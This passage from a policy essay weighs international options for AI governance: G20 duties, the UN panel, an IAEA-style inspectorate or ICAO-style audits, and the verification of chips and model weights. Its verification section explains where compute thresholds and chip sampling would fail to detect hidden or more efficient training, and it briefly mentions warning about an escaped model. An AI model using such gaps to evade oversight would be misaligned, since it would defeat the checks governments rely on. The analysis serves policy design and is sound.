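The G20's great advantage is that it includes the United States, China, the EU and India without 170 other governments. It cannot compel anyone, but The Next Web points out that national regulators cite the G20's language when they act at home. *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) finds a consistently cooperative approach to AI in nine years of G20 documents. That is encouraging, but it is not a very demanding test of cooperation, since the documents avoid the rivalry between the great powers.

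The G20 can also issue statements that some members don't fully accept. In September China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers (MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade*, 2026). The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, which treated AI mainly as a tool for development, went ahead without the United States (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). Burnham could also go ahead without the United States in Manchester. The resulting compact would leave out most frontier developers, but its signatories could still require reports from any company that sells models in their markets.

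The UN can offer legitimacy. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue in which all governments can discuss them. The dialogue moves from Geneva to New York in 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper for New York University, argues that the UN must lead on global AI governance. The case is strongest for countries with no seat in any other forum. However, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and the UN process covers only civilian AI, so it would only partly cover an incident that armed forces had mistaken for an attack. The panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report that began at Bletchley. Two reports could confuse ministers, but a finding that both groups of scientists reached would be harder to dismiss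 as Western or Chinese.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. It presents the body as a way for developing countries to share in AI, but Western governments may suspect that it would mainly spread Chinese technology and standards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart at that year's summits. Rival bodies would widen the divide if each admitted only one side's partners.

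The channel that Washington and Beijing have promised each other would, once it works, be the quickest of the six for warning about an escaped model, but other countries would hear only what the two chose to tell them. The best arrangement is probably for the G20 to agree on the duties, the institutes to write the tests, the American-Chinese channel to carry the most urgent alerts, and the UN panel to explain the science to everyone. This arrangement would also fit Washington's wish for no new institutions.

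### An inspectorate for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need a much stronger body, something like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. In June 2026 Sam Altman proposed a more modest international forum for testing standards. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared it to an international financial body, according to Ground News' *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*.

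An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would register large data centres, send inspectors to check how they are used, and report violations. This would give governments a reason they now lack to believe a rival's promise to pause a dangerous line of research.

The IAEA is a discouraging precedent in one important respect. It cannot compel inspections in the United States or China, the two countries whose AI most needs inspecting. Its compulsory inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including these two, let inspectors in only where they choose. The agency reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. It also got a stronger right to inspect undeclared sites only after its inspections failed in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors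 visited the sites Iraq declared while the country ran a secret weapons programme.

Aviation offers a less intrusive approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments supervise airlines and leaves inspecting the airlines to national regulators. An AI version could check whether the British, American and Chinese testing bodies had enough staff, followed the shared method and acted on bad results. Auditors would not need a copy of any AI model. They would miss any danger that a competent national tester had missed, and they could not stop a government from hiding a laboratory. Still, countries could start such audits in 2028, whereas an AI inspectorate with real powers might take a decade.

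### Checking chips and software

Most ideas for verifying limits on AI start with the chips, because a model can be copied perfectly and has no physical quantity that inspectors could measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats about eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. AI chips are also physical objects, and they are numerous, expensive and use a lot of electricity. Nearly all the most advanced ones are made in Taiwan, so its absence from the G20 complicates any agreement on chips.

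Suppose states agreed to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A run of that size would take about 2.9 million days on one chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A company with 30,000 such chips could finish in 97 days, using roughly 40 megawatts of power. An operation of that size is hard to hide from satellites, chip sellers and the local electricity company. But if better methods made training ten times more efficient, the company could train the same model in the same time with only 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts, and the rule would no longer cover it.

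Inspectors could also check what declared chips were being used for. Suppose they could reliably examine 50 of a laboratory's chips, chosen at random. If the laboratory secretly used 1 chip in 20 for a forbidden project, the inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^50). If it used 1 in 100, their chance would fall to 39%. They couldn't sample chips in a building they didn't know about, so neither figure applies to those.

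Software is harder to verify. A company can give inspectors a "hash", a short code calculated from a model's weights that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors can then confirm that the model running in a hospital is the one they tested, without seeing how it works. A hash cannot prove that the company has no other, more dangerous model. Nor can inspectors easily tell what a chip is for, since a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to help design its next model. Amodei has outlined a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times, and this would be among the hardest limits to verify.

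For now, governments could probably detect a very large undeclared training project, but not a small one or a change in how a company uses its existing models. A rule about reporting incidents could work with much weaker checks, because the victim often has its own evidence.

### Reasons to refuse

The Next Web points out that American reluctance is partly self-interest, since a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight. A better argument is that an institution designed in 2027 might not suit the technology of 2030, and international bodies are slow to correct their mistakes. Washington also worries that American firms would obey a limit while others cheated. These are strong objections to a permanent regulator or a cap that nobody can verify, but much weaker ones to a list of contacts and a common test, which would cost American companies little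 and help the United States learn of dangers from abroad.

China's objection to outside access also has a basis in experience. US officials later acknowledged that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for spying. An inspector who can examine a model's weights can learn how to copy or sabotage it, and the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. China could therefore accept hashes, shared test methods and audits of its regulator long before it let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. If it refused these measures too, other countries would have reason to doubt that protecting secrets was its main concern.

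Smaller states fear that a few powers will write the rules and then decide who gets the technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability, according to Ground News, and no other government had a vote. In 2025 the chair of a G20 task force on AI had recorded the need for "meaningful participation of all nations" (G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025)). A meeting of 193 governments would struggle to agree on a detailed text by November 2027, so Britain has a reason to start with a smaller group. It could still send drafts to countries outside the G20 and give every country that signs the same incident alerts. Burnham has already offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other governments, and a country with no testers of its own might value that more than a seat at the talks in Manchester.
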